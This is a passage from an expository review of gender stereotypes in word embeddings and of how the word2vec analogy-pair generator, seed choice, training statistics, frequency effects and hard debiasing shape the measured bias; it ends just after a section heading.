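Zhang and colleagues apply the same objection to the pair generator. They describe it as searching for words x and y with ‖x − y‖ = 1, which means a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. Since "she" and "he" are also similar (0.61), they conclude that the method is "simply returning word pairs with a high similarity".

The original condition is ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, so the cosine must be at least 0.5. Misstating this condition does not weaken the argument, because the correct version allows pairs that are even more alike. As the argument claims, the condition guarantees that every generated pair is similar. In the real embedding, a cosine of 0.5 is more than three standard deviations above the average for random words.

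But distance only decides which pairs can be ranked. The program then ranks them by direction, which their argument leaves out. If it simply returned similar pairs, the list would be full of plurals and near-synonyms, like the one the parallelogram distance produced. "Apples" and "apple" easily pass the threshold, but their score is close to zero unless one of them leans much more toward "she" than the other.

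The similarity between "she" and "he" also affects 3CosAdd and the pair generator differently. In 3CosAdd, more similar seeds give a shorter step, which leaves the target closer to the query word. The pair generator uses a cosine, which ignores the length of the seed difference, so the limit argument doesn't apply to it. Similar seeds could still be a problem, because a short difference may contain proportionally more noise.

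The scores in the replication by Ellis and colleagues measure how closely the ranked pairs align with the seed direction. The last column gives each score divided by 0.09, the standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues found for random differences.

| Pair | Rank | Score | Standard deviations above random |
|---|---|---|---|
| her, his | 1 | 0.68 | 7.6 |
| petite, lanky | 5 | 0.48 | 5.3 |
| queens, kings | 47 | 0.37 | 4.1 |
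| registered nurse, physician | 79 | 0.32 | 3.6 |
| sewing, carpentry | 100 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| midwife, doctor | 154 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| homemaker, schoolteacher | 774 | 0.16 | 1.8 |

The pair petite–lanky ranks far above queens–kings, even though only queens and kings differ in gender by definition. A difference in usage can therefore score as high as a difference in meaning.

For a pair chosen in advance, three standard deviations would be good evidence that its difference has something in common with the she–he difference. But the program picks pairs because they score high, and a search through enough candidates will find some high scores by chance. Suppose each of the roughly 26,000 words in the vocabulary had ten possible partners within the distance threshold. That would make 260,000 comparisons, and if the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.09, about 120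 would exceed 0.30 by chance.

In the replication, only about 100 words had a partner that scored this high, including words in obvious gender pairs such as "her" and "his". Either the words have fewer close partners than assumed, or the scores of similar words vary less than those of random ones. The baseline from random differences therefore can't show how many lower-ranked pairs are accidents. This hardly matters at the top of the list, because pairs like "herself" and "himself" or "businesswoman" and "businessman" would not fill the first places by chance.

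Ellis and colleagues also ran the generator after hard debiasing, which directly tests whether similarity alone produces the pairs. Debiasing removes one of 300 directions from the gender-neutral words. "Registered nurse" and "physician" scored 0.32 before debiasing, so the seed direction accounts for only about a tenth of the squared distance between them, and removing it leaves the two words about as similar as before. Yet after debiasing, the best partner the program could find for "registered nurse" was "nursing", with a score of 0.03. For "sewing" it was "yarn", with 0.04.

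Some drop was inevitable, since debiasing removes the gender component that the score measures. But the drop also shows that the pairs' high ranking depended on more than word similarity. The words were still similar after debiasing, and the pairs disappeared from the top of the list because the gender component was gone.

### Measuring similarity and direction separately

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, studied the same confusion between similarity and direction, but for word relations in general. They asked whether the criticism of analogies means that embeddings don't represent relations, or only that the usual test detects them poorly.

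They began by splitting the 3CosAdd score into parts. For "man is to brother as woman is to sister", the score is proportional to

$$\overrightarrow{\text{brother}}\cdot\overrightarrow{\text{sister}}\;+\;(\overrightarrow{\text{woman}}-\overrightarrow{\text{man}})\cdot(\overrightarrow{\text{sister}}-\overrightarrow{\text{brother}})\;+\;(\overrightarrow{\text{woman}}-\overrightarrow{\text{man}})\cdot\overrightarrow{\text{brother}}$$

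The first term measures how similar "brother" and "sister" are. The second measures how parallel the two steps are, which is what the test is meant to measure. The third doesn't depend on the answer. Fournier and colleagues computed the three terms for the Google News embedding on a test set of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The first term was large throughout, and the second was usually smaller, though always positive.

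Zhang and colleagues are thus right that similarity contributes a great deal to 3CosAdd answers. Their explanation, that the seeds are so close that the step between them nearly vanishes, fits the evidence less well. Fournier and colleagues rejected the idea that the steps are too short, because they are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The problem is that the steps for a given relation aren't parallel enough to lead reliably to the right word.

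They then proposed two measures that leave similarity out. One of them, the *offset concentration score*, is the average cosine between all the steps in a relation, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing. A high score isn't enough to show that the embedding represents capitals, because if all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the step from France to Beijing also points roughly the same way.

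The *pairing consistency score* deals with this by comparing correct pairs with shuffled ones. It is the probability that the steps from one word to the other in two correct pairs are more parallel than the steps in two mismatched pairs. A score of 0.5 means the pairing makes no difference, and 1 means the steps in correct pairs are always more parallel.

| Type of relation | Average cosine, correct pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
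|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (noun, plural) | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Derivation (one word formed from another) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge (country, capital) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

All four types are above 0.5, though the last two only barely, so the embedding represents relations as directions. For general knowledge, most of the apparent regularity remains after shuffling.

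The standard analogy test gives a distorted picture of how consistent word pairs are. Scores are higher for general knowledge than for derivation (20% correct against 16%), although derivation pairs are clearly more consistent. On inflection, Numberbatch, an embedding that includes information from a database of general knowledge, scores far below word2vec (36% against 69%), although its pairing consistency is higher. Fournier and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the standard test and measure the directions directly.

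These pairing scores are averages over many relations and don't include a separate value for gender. The average cosine among the ten gender differences is 0.5, well above any value in the table, but those differences come from hand-picked pairs of common words.

Concentration is also less of a problem for gender than for capitals. Finding a country's capital requires picking the right city, but a gender direction only has to separate female words from male ones. Correct pairing still matters because "sister" and "brother" share nearly everything except gender, so subtracting one from the other leaves mostly gender. The difference between "sister" and "he" also includes the difference between relatives and pronouns.

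### Shuffled and random seeds

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tried this kind of shuffling on the gender pairs. They trained small embeddings on 8,888 *New York Times* articles from April to June 2016 and repeated the principal component analysis with the original pairs, with the same words paired at random, and with random words. Only the original pairs produced a single dominant component, though the shuffled pairs did better than random words. The researchers found similar instability in the Google News embedding.

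They also listed the words at the two ends of each component:

- With the original pairs, "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant" were at one end, and "his", "himself", "syndergaard", "baseball" and "pitching" at the other.
- With the shuffled pairs, "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" were all at the same end, so this component had more to do with family than with gender.
- With random pairs, the ends had no recognizable theme. One included "eurozone" and "downturn", the other "danced" and "garcia".

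This is good evidence that properly matched pairs isolate gender, but the first list shows that the direction isn't purely about gender. Noah Syndergaard was a pitcher for the New York Mets, and the articles come from the first months of a baseball season. The component also reflects what the newspaper tended to write about men at the time.

Obvious pairings don't always work best. For words about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling the pairs produced a component that explained more of the variance than the one from the intended pairs. Gender may be an unusually favorable case, because English has many pairs of words that differ in little besides gender.

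Antoniak and Mimno also generated many artificial seed sets and found that the first component explained less variance when the two sets were more similar (correlation −0.67). This supports a weaker version of Zhang and colleagues' concern. Similar seeds can make the direction less distinct, though they don't turn the method into a search for similar words.

Researchers often give little thought to their seeds. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had reused seeds from earlier work, often that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and many didn't explain their choice. Zhang and colleagues note that Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no reason in their 2016 paper for choosing their ten pairs, and that they used one pair to look for bias but ten to remove it.

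The choice of seed words can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno compared how closely six sets of female seed words were associated with unpleasantness in book reviews. The sets gave similar results for romance novels but widely varying ones for history and biography, so a scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could get different answers from different sets.

### The control that is missing

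These studies test the seed direction by its effect on single words or on principal components. None of them had people judge pairs generated from seeds unrelated to gender, a baseline that the 2016 crowd ratings also lack.

To separate the effect of the she–he direction from that of word similarity, the words in each control seed pair should be about as similar as "she" and "he", with a cosine near 0.61. Some seed pairs could be meaningful and others random. The program would generate 150 pairs from each seed pair, using the same vocabulary and distance threshold. Researchers would then mix all the generated pairs, present each as "woman is to x as man is to y", and ask people who didn't know the pairs' origin which ones were stereotypes.

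If the unrelated seeds produced nearly as many stereotypes as "she" and "he" did, the 19% in the original study would mostly reflect word similarity and the raters' imagination. Reversing half the pairs would provide another check, because people should call "woman is to sewing as man is to carpentry" a stereotype much more often than the reverse.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Antoniak and Mimno came closest with their random and shuffled seeds, but they used these to study components and didn't generate pairs for people to rate. The experiment would be inexpensive even with several control lists if it used ten raters per pair, as the original study did.

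## What do the pairs reveal about the text the embedding was trained on?

Word2vec learns only from text. If "sewing" and "carpentry" differ in roughly the same direction as "she" and "he", the cause must be either the news stories Google used or the way the program turned them into vectors. The difference between two words' vectors reflects which neighboring words are more common around each. The sewing-carpentry difference is therefore similar in direction to the she-he difference to the extent that the words more common around "sewing" than around "carpentry" are also more common around "she" than around "he".

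### From word counts to directions

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked out this mechanism for the skip-gram version of word2vec. They start with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x,c)=\log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

A value of 0 means that x and c occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a positive value means that they do so more often. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg had proved that if skip-gram could fit its training text perfectly, the dot product of x's word vector and c's neighbor vector would equal PMI(x, c) minus a constant. Writing the same equation for a second word y and subtracting it removes both the constant and the overall frequency of c:

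$$(\vec{x}-\vec{y})\cdot\vec{c}=\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c\mid y)}$$

Here p(c | x) is the share of the words near x that are c. It follows that x − y equals she − he exactly when

$$\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c\mid y)}=\frac{p(c\mid\text{she})}{p(c\mid\text{he})}$$

for every word c in the vocabulary. The developers of GloVe, another program that learns embeddings from co-occurrence counts, had proposed this rule in 2014 without proving it.

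Suppose "pregnant" is nine times as common near "she" as near "he". For "she is to he as queen is to king" to be a perfect analogy, "pregnant" must also be nine times as common near "queen" as near "king". If "throne" is equally common near both pronouns, it must also be equally common near "queen" and "king".

The pair generator requires less, because it compares only directions. If x − y is parallel to she − he but half as long, "pregnant" needs to be only three times as common near x as near y, rather than nine, because halving the logarithm of a ratio gives its square root. For most generated pairs, x − y is far from parallel to she − he. Sewing and carpentry scored 0.30 in the replication by Ellis and colleagues, so only 9% of the squared distance between them lies along the she − he direction. The rest presumably reflects other differences, such as fabric versus wood.

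Under stronger assumptions, the theory also gives a meaning to each word's projection. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, derived that the projection of a word w on the she–he direction is

$$K\,\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{she})}{p(w\mid\text{he})}$$

where K is a positive number that is the same for every w. A projection thus measures how much more common a word is near "she" than near "he", and the gap between two projections compares two such ratios. If "nurse" were four times as common near "she" as near "he", and "surgeon" half as common, the gap would be K log 8. It would be just as large if "surgeon" were equally common near both pronouns and "nurse" eight times as common near "she".

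The generator divides by the distance between x and y. In the idealized theory, this distance also reflects the training text, since it is smaller the more often the two words occur near each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this prediction on Wikipedia and found a correlation of 0.50, so the theory captures a real tendency but leaves much unexplained.

The theory fits rare words worst. Analogies that paired countries with their capitals were correct 95.4% of the time, and these pairs typically occur near each other thousands of times in Wikipedia. Analogies that paired countries with their currencies were correct 9.2% of the time, and these pairs have a median of 19 such occurrences. A generated pair of rare words is therefore weaker evidence about the text than a pair of common words.

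The formulas also apply only loosely to the Google News embedding, which comes from the continuous bag-of-words version and has far too few dimensions to reproduce every co-occurrence. The pair generator divides every vector by its length, a step that isn't part of the theory.

### Pairs whose words never meet

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) examines the imperfect fit by comparing 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words, built from Wikipedia in several ways. Vectors that matched the table of PMI values as closely as possible scored 8.4% on the Google analogy test, compared with 68.0% for word2vec.

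The approximation fails because of words that almost never occur together. Their PMI is a huge negative number, so the approximation spends most of its capacity on them. Karkada and colleagues replaced PMI with a similar quantity:

$$\frac{p(x,c)-p(x)\,p(c)}{\tfrac12\left[p(x,c)+p(x)\,p(c)\right]}$$

This measure also compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance, but it always stays between −2 and 2. Vectors that approximate a table of its values answered 66.3% of the analogy questions, almost as many as word2vec. A simplified version of word2vec provably learns the strongest patterns in the table one after another until it runs out of dimensions. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography.

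A relation such as gender is usually spread over several of these patterns. Karkada and colleagues found that the differences between the words in related pairs behave like one shared direction plus random noise. In the Google News embedding, the differences for the ten gender pairs have a mean cosine of 0.5 with one another. As a rough estimate, if everything they don't share is independent noise, about half of each difference's squared length is common to all ten pairs and the rest is specific to that pair. Some of what the generator finds with "she" and "he" may therefore reflect how journalists use these two pronouns rather than gender in general.

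But why should different pairs share a direction at all? Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose that each word has a list of attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbors independently of the others. In symbols,

$$p(i,j)=p(i)\,p(j)\prod_{k}P^{(k)}\!\left(\alpha_i^{(k)},\alpha_j^{(k)}\right)$$

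where α is +1 or −1 for each attribute k, and the factor P⁽ᵏ⁾ shows how much more or less often words with those two values occur together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If two words differ only in gender, all the other terms cancel when we subtract one word from the other, and what remains is the same for king and queen as for man and woman.

Real words are more complicated than this. Many have several senses, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, and sewing and carpentry differ in much more than gender. In this simplified picture, a stereotyped pair arises when a word that is not feminine by definition appears in some of the same contexts as words that are.

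The model also explains why analogies still worked when Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) removed the text in which the two words of a pair such as king and queen occur together. Korchinski and colleagues got a similar result by deleting these co-occurrences from a table of Wikipedia counts. With eight attributes, their model has 256 words, so its co-occurrence table has 65,536 entries. Only 256 of these entries are for two words that differ only in gender. The gender direction remains after they are deleted because thousands of other entries still support it.

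*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extended this explanation to attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year. The months form a circle in an embedding, and the circle largely remains when every sentence that mentions two months is removed from the training text. Many other words also vary with the seasons, and their co-occurrences with the names of the months are enough to put the months in order.

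Each word got its position separately, from all the words that appeared near it in the text, so nurse and surgeon could become a pair even if no article mentioned both. A search for sentences that contrast nurses with surgeons would therefore miss most of what produced the pair.

### Why people write "male nurse"

Counting phrases can give a misleading picture of what a text associates with women and men. Writers use "male nurse" more often than "female nurse", although most nurses are women. People mention what is unusual and leave out what they expect readers to assume, a habit known as reporting bias. Someone who counted only these two phrases would conclude that nursing is a male occupation.

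Word2vec avoids part of this problem because it uses all the words within a few places of "nurse". An article about a woman who works as a nurse may never call her female, but it will almost certainly contain "she" and "her", because English writers have to choose a pronoun even when a person's gender isn't worth mentioning. This helps explain why "nurse" is so much closer to "she" than to "he" in the Google News embedding.

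Words that share many neighbors also end up close together in the embedding, even if they rarely appear together, an effect that researchers call second-order similarity. "Sewing" may lean toward "she" partly because it occurs near words for clothes and fabrics, which often occur near "she", and this can happen without any sentence about a woman sewing.

The escape is only partial, because the training text also contains phrases like "male nurse". Such phrases would explain why "female" and "male" did so poorly as a seed pair in the tests by Bolukbasi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Journalists write "male" and "female" mostly where a person's gender is relevant or unexpected, so each word often appears near words stereotypically associated with the other gender.

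### Does training add bias of its own?

An embedding could exaggerate the associations in its training text. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and measured each word's gender lean in two ways. First, they counted how often the word occurred near "she" and near "he" in the text, and used the formula above to calculate the projection it would have if the embedding fitted the text perfectly. Then they measured the word's actual projection. They did this for each of the ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used and averaged the results.

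They compared three groups of words. The first came from pairs in the 2016 study that crowdworkers had called appropriate, and the second from pairs called stereotyped. The third was a random sample of other words that occur at least 10,000 times in Wikipedia. The table gives the average strength of each group's lean, whether toward women or men.

| Group | Number of words | Lean expected from the text | Lean in the embedding | Change |
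|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition ("queen") | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| Stereotyped ("nurse") | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Neutral ("speed") | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

Neutral words make up most of the vocabulary, and training left them about as gendered, on average, as they were in the text (p = 0.84 for the change). But it nearly doubled the average gender lean of stereotyped words and more than doubled that of words gendered by definition.

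The effect on pairs can be even larger. Here are the figures for six of the words. Negative numbers mean the word leans toward women.

| Word | Expected from the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |

In direct counts of nearby words in Wikipedia, "nurse" and "doctor" differ by only 0.055, about an eighth of the gap between "queen" and "king" (0.423). In the embedding, they differ by 0.988, almost as much as "queen" and "king" (1.026). The pair is therefore among the most clearly gendered in the embedding, although the counts show little gender difference.

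Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order similarity. "King" occurs near "man" less often than the closeness of their vectors suggests, but the two words appear near many of the same words. The embedding has too few dimensions to record every co-occurrence count exactly, so the program moves words with similar neighbors closer together.

Whether this counts as added bias depends on what we compare the embedding with. Reporting bias affects direct counts. In those counts, "doctor" and "architect" both lean slightly toward women, which probably doesn't reflect who held these jobs. In the embedding, "architect" is on the male side and "doctor" is close to neutral. For "architect", the indirect evidence may have corrected a misleading count. In this experiment, "amplification" means that an embedding is more gendered than direct co-occurrence would predict, which isn't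 the same as being more gendered than the text as a whole.

The choice of words also favors the result. The stereotyped words come from pairs that the generator selected because they differed strongly along the she–he direction in another embedding, while the neutral words are a random sample. Chance can't explain why the same stereotyped words stand out again in an embedding trained on different text. But if second-order similarity helped put them on the 2016 list, it will tend to strengthen their gender associations in the Wikipedia embedding too. Stereotyped words that people chose without using an embedding might show less amplification.

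Converting counts to projections requires two constants, which the researchers had to estimate. A wrong estimate would make every word look either more gendered or less gendered in the text than in the embedding. The close match for neutral words suggests that the estimates were about right.

### Tracing a bias to its documents

If an embedding reflects its training text, changing the text should change the bias. Brunet and colleagues, in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), tested this on *New York Times* articles. Retraining the embedding without each article in turn would take far too long, so they used influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if a given piece of data were left out. They then removed the articles with the greatest estimated influence and retrained. According to *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021),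 the estimates agreed closely with the results of retraining.

The researchers measured how much more strongly science words were associated with men, and arts words with women. They used WEAT, a test that compares average similarities between sets of words and gives scores of up to 2. A word2vec embedding trained on all the articles scored 1.35. After they removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, the score fell to 0.11. These articles made up less than 1% of the collection, and the embedding solved analogies about as well without them.

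Brunet and colleagues had picked the articles by their influence on a GloVe embedding, so checking for a drop in word2vec was a fairly demanding test. The drop shows that the association came from identifiable text and not from a quirk of one program.

This is compatible with the finding that analogies survive the deletion of all text where "king" and "queen" occur together, because the two experiments remove different things. Text containing both words of a pair contributes only a tiny part of each word's gender lean, whereas Brunet and colleagues deliberately looked for the articles that mattered most. A bias can come from many words and still depend heavily on a small share of the articles.

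This result also affects how to interpret a generated pair. If a small fraction of articles can produce most of an association, "she is to sewing as he is to carpentry" may be on the list because of a few sections of the newspaper, such as obituaries or craft columns, rather than because of how journalists in general write.

### Do the associations match the real world?

A newspaper could write about nurses without prejudice and still use "she" more often than "he" for them, because most nurses are women. Several studies have compared embeddings with employment figures to see how closely they agree.

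In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measured how strongly a GloVe embedding trained on web text associated each of 50 occupations with women or men. These associations had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States, which means they accounted for about 80% of the variation. Garg and colleagues made a similar comparison with the Google News embedding in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), and found that the gender lean of an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in women's share of the jobs (r² = 0.499).

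Garg and colleagues also trained embeddings on American text from different periods of the twentieth century. Some stereotypes weakened over time and others grew stronger, and the gender associations of occupations followed the share of women who worked in them. An embedding therefore reflects the period its text comes from, and a stereotyped pair from old news stories may be out of date.

These correlations make it harder to attribute a pair such as nurse and surgeon only to journalists' prejudice. The pair could come from accurate reports about a workforce in which most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, from stories that describe nurses in stereotypically feminine terms, or from editors who prefer to interview male surgeons. All three would move the vectors in the same direction.

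Some stereotypes have no employment figure to compare them with. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, looked at broader measures of inequality. The paper appeared online in January 2026, but the researchers had presented the work at a workshop in 2019. They trained a separate embedding on English-language tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. They then calculated how far themed word lists leaned toward women or men in each embedding.

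In countries where words about government were more strongly associated with women, women tended to have more political power, although the association accounted for only 28% of the variation in that power. In US regions where words about threats were more strongly associated with women, women tended to earn less compared with men, and the association accounted for 51% of the variation in relative earnings. Lists of random words never accounted for more than 9%.

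The random lists are a useful control, but the largest figures still need some caution. The researchers compared nine themes with 18 international statistics and nine others with five American ones. With 207 comparisons, the highest result will usually look stronger than the underlying relationship. English-language tweets are also a poor sample of how people talk in countries where most people speak another language.

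These studies started with lists of occupations or other words, not generated pairs, and measured how far each word leaned toward women or men. Their results are relevant to the pairs because the generator uses a very similar measurement, the gap between two projections. They support the claim that "nurse" leans toward "she" for reasons found in the text and in the job market, but they don't show whether "surgeon" is a meaningful partner for "nurse".

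### Common and rare words

Gender scores can also reflect how common a word is. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. This difference is itself an imbalance, but a measure of stereotypes should separate it from the contexts in which women and men appear.

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) tested whether embeddings separate a word's gender associations from its frequency. The researchers trained embeddings on five different random shuffles of all the words in Wikipedia. Shuffling keeps the number of times each word occurs but destroys every real association, so no word should lean toward women or men. But common words leaned toward men. With skip-gram, the lean grew with frequency and was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. A score the researchers calculated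 directly from counts, without an embedding, did not clearly depend on frequency.

One cause is that cosine similarity divides by the length of a word's vector, which depends on how common the word is. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that, in the idealized theory, a word with no gender association has equal cosine similarity to "she" and "he" only if the two pronouns are equally common.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested how the frequency of "he" relative to "she" affects gender scores. They randomly removed sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences of the word were left, while "she" stayed almost as common as before. Random removal shouldn't change the kinds of sentences in which "he" appears, yet the gender scores changed considerably. The effect was strongest in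 GloVe, where "war" and "battle" could lean more toward women than "hostess" did. With skip-gram, it was mostly limited to very common words.

For the published pairs, this is probably a minor problem. Valentini and colleagues found a large shift toward men in the Google News embedding only among the 100 most common words, and words like "sewing" and "nurse" are far less common. The generator also subtracts one word's projection from the other's, so a shift cancels out unless it affects the two words differently, for instance because one is much more common.

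Some of the sports pairs might meet that condition. "Baseball" and "football", on the "he" side, are presumably much more common in American news than their "she" counterparts, "softball" and "volleyball". Google never published the word counts for its embedding, but the vectors are sorted by frequency, so anyone could check whether the words on the "he" side are generally more common. The shuffling test would be harder to repeat for Google News, because it requires the original text.

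### The missing news stories

Google released the vectors but not the news articles they were trained on, so nobody outside the company can count how often "sewing" occurs near "she" or find the articles that separated "carpentry" from "sewing". Since "carpentry" is close to neutral, the pair probably comes more from how the news covered sewing. But the vectors don't show whether the articles on sewing were about hobbies, factory work or fashion, or even whether they described the people who sew as women.

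Public collections of text don't have this limitation. Researchers could generate pairs from an embedding of Wikipedia or the *New York Times*, use the method of Brunet and colleagues to find the articles that most influence a pair's score, and retrain without them to see whether the pair disappears. They could then read those articles and judge whether they contain stereotypes or merely report who does what. No published study appears to have done this for generated pairs.

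## Can the analogies measure how biased an embedding is, or whether debiasing worked?

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the generated pairs to test a debiasing procedure. They changed the Google News embedding to remove its gender bias, generated a new list of pairs and had crowdworkers judge it as before. The share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%, and they concluded that the procedure had effectively reduced the stereotypes in the embedding. That conclusion depends on two assumptions that are not reliably true: that the share goes down when an embedding becomes less biased, and that a low share means little bias is left.

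### What a measure needs

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, set out two requirements for a bias score. The first is comparability, which means that the highest and lowest possible scores must not depend on where an embedding places the gendered words. Otherwise nobody can use the score to compare two embeddings, or one embedding before and after debiasing. The second is trustworthiness, which means that a score may take its "no bias" value only if every word tested is equally similar to the female and the male words. A score fails this requirement if it takes that value because opposite leanings cancel out on average, since each leaning can still do harm.

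The share of stereotyped pairs meets neither requirement. The list always has 150 places, and appropriate pairs like queen and king take some of them. They took 71 on the original list, so the highest share stereotypes could reach depends on how many appropriate pairs the vocabulary supplies. A share of zero would not guarantee that the embedding is free of stereotypes either, since family terms and gendered job titles could fill the list and leave nurse and surgeon in 151st place.

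A ranked list is also insensitive to the strength of a bias. Write p for the gap between two words' projections on the seed direction, and r for the distance between the words in all other directions. The pair's score is then

$$S=\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+r^2}}=\frac{p/r}{\sqrt{(p/r)^2+1}}$$

which rises whenever p/r rises. If someone halved the gender component of every word in the embedding, every p/r would halve too, and the pairs would stay in the same order. A few might change places because of the distance threshold and the scaling of vectors to length 1. Otherwise the program would print the same list, and raters would again call about 19% of it stereotyped, although the embedding would be only half as gendered.

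The score depends only on the difference between two words, so it doesn't measure how strongly either word is associated with women or men. An embedding that links every job with women could produce the same pairs of occupations. The share of analogies judged to be stereotypes also depends on the raters and on how many votes count as a majority.

### How hard debiasing works

The procedure that brought the share down to 6% is called hard debiasing. It begins with the gender direction $\vec{g}$, a vector of length 1 that the researchers obtained from their ten gender pairs by principal component analysis. The program then *neutralizes* every word that is not gendered by definition. It subtracts the part of the word's vector that lies along $\vec{g}$ and scales the rest back to length 1. Last, it *equalizes* pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Both words get the same vector outside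 the gender direction, and equal and opposite components along it:

$$\vec{\nu}+\sqrt{1-\|\vec{\nu}\|^2}\;\vec{g}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \vec{\nu}-\sqrt{1-\|\vec{\nu}\|^2}\;\vec{g}$$

Here $\vec{\nu}$ is the average of the two original vectors with its gender component removed. After this step, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

Somebody has to decide which words to exempt from neutralizing, because otherwise "queen" and "king" would lose their gender too. The researchers searched dictionary definitions for words like "female" and "husband" and then chose by hand, exempting 218 of 26,377 words. When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral. For the full embedding of 3 million entries, they trained a classifier on these words to extend the list, which grew to 6,449.

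### Why the share had to fall

After equalizing, "she" and "he" differ only along $\vec{g}$, so the seed direction is $\vec{g}$ itself. After neutralizing, a neutral word has no component along $\vec{g}$. For any two neutral words x and y, the top of the fraction in the pair score is therefore

$$\vec{g}\cdot(\vec{x}-\vec{y})=\vec{g}\cdot\vec{x}-\vec{g}\cdot\vec{y}=0-0=0$$

Every pair of neutral words scores 0, whatever the words are. The program ranks pairs from the highest score down, so "nurse" and "surgeon" now come after every pair that has any gender difference at all. (The small positive scores that remained in the replication by Ellis and colleagues presumably arose because "she" and "he" kept some difference in other directions.)

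After debiasing, only a pair with at least one exempted word can score above 0, and every pair on the printed list contains one. Sorting the stereotyped pairs by whether they contain an exempted word shows which pairs account for the fall.

| Pairs with six or more stereotype votes | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral words (nurse, surgeon) | 24 | 0 |
| At least one exempted word (hostess, bartender) | 5 | 9 |
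| Total | 29 | 9 |

The drop from 24 to 0 follows from the algebra, regardless of how the crowdworkers judged the pairs. In the other group, the number of stereotyped pairs went up. The nine that remain, with the exempted words in italics, are *hostess* and bartender, *ballerina* and dancer, *colts* and mares, "*ma*" and "na", salesperson and *salesman*, *diva* and superstar, *witches* and vampires, hair salon and *barbershop*, and *maid* and housekeeper.

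The stereotyped analogies that remain after debiasing don't measure the remaining bias either. "Bartender" has no gender component after debiasing, so the score of hostess and bartender comes entirely from "hostess". Because all neutral words now have zero projection on the gender direction, the best neutral partner for an exempted word that leans toward "she" is the closest one. This explains pairs like maid and housekeeper, or hens and chickens. Eight of ten workers called hostess and bartender a stereotype, and it may well be one as a statement about society, but it no longer reflects a link between bartenders and men in the embedding.

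To show that debiasing had done no damage, the researchers also reported that the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Counting pairs with six or more votes gives a similar result, with 71 before debiasing and 72 after. But the 72 include some odd pairs, such as "suitor" and "takeover bid", which eight workers accepted as appropriate, and "semen" and "saliva", which seven accepted.

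Ethayarajh and colleagues objected that generating a new list is an unorthodox way to test debiasing, because it doesn't show whether the good analogies survived and the bad ones disappeared. They followed known pairs through the procedure instead, in a skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia. With the extended list of exempted words, 80.0% of the strongly gendered stereotyped pairs survived and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, the reverse of what debiasing should achieve. They blamed the list, which exempts "wolf cub" and "Au Lait". (They also said that it omits "godfather", but the 2016 paper includes that word among its 218.)

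Their own rule for choosing the words preserved 94.9% of the appropriate pairs and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The comparison probably overstates the rule's advantage, because they built it partly from stereotyped pairs like those in the test. The 16.5% is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 results, where almost all the family terms survived. Still, the algebra supports their main point. A stereotyped pair can keep its gender difference only if the procedure exempts one of its words, so the test result depends heavily on the list of exemptions.

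### Can the old gender leanings be recovered?

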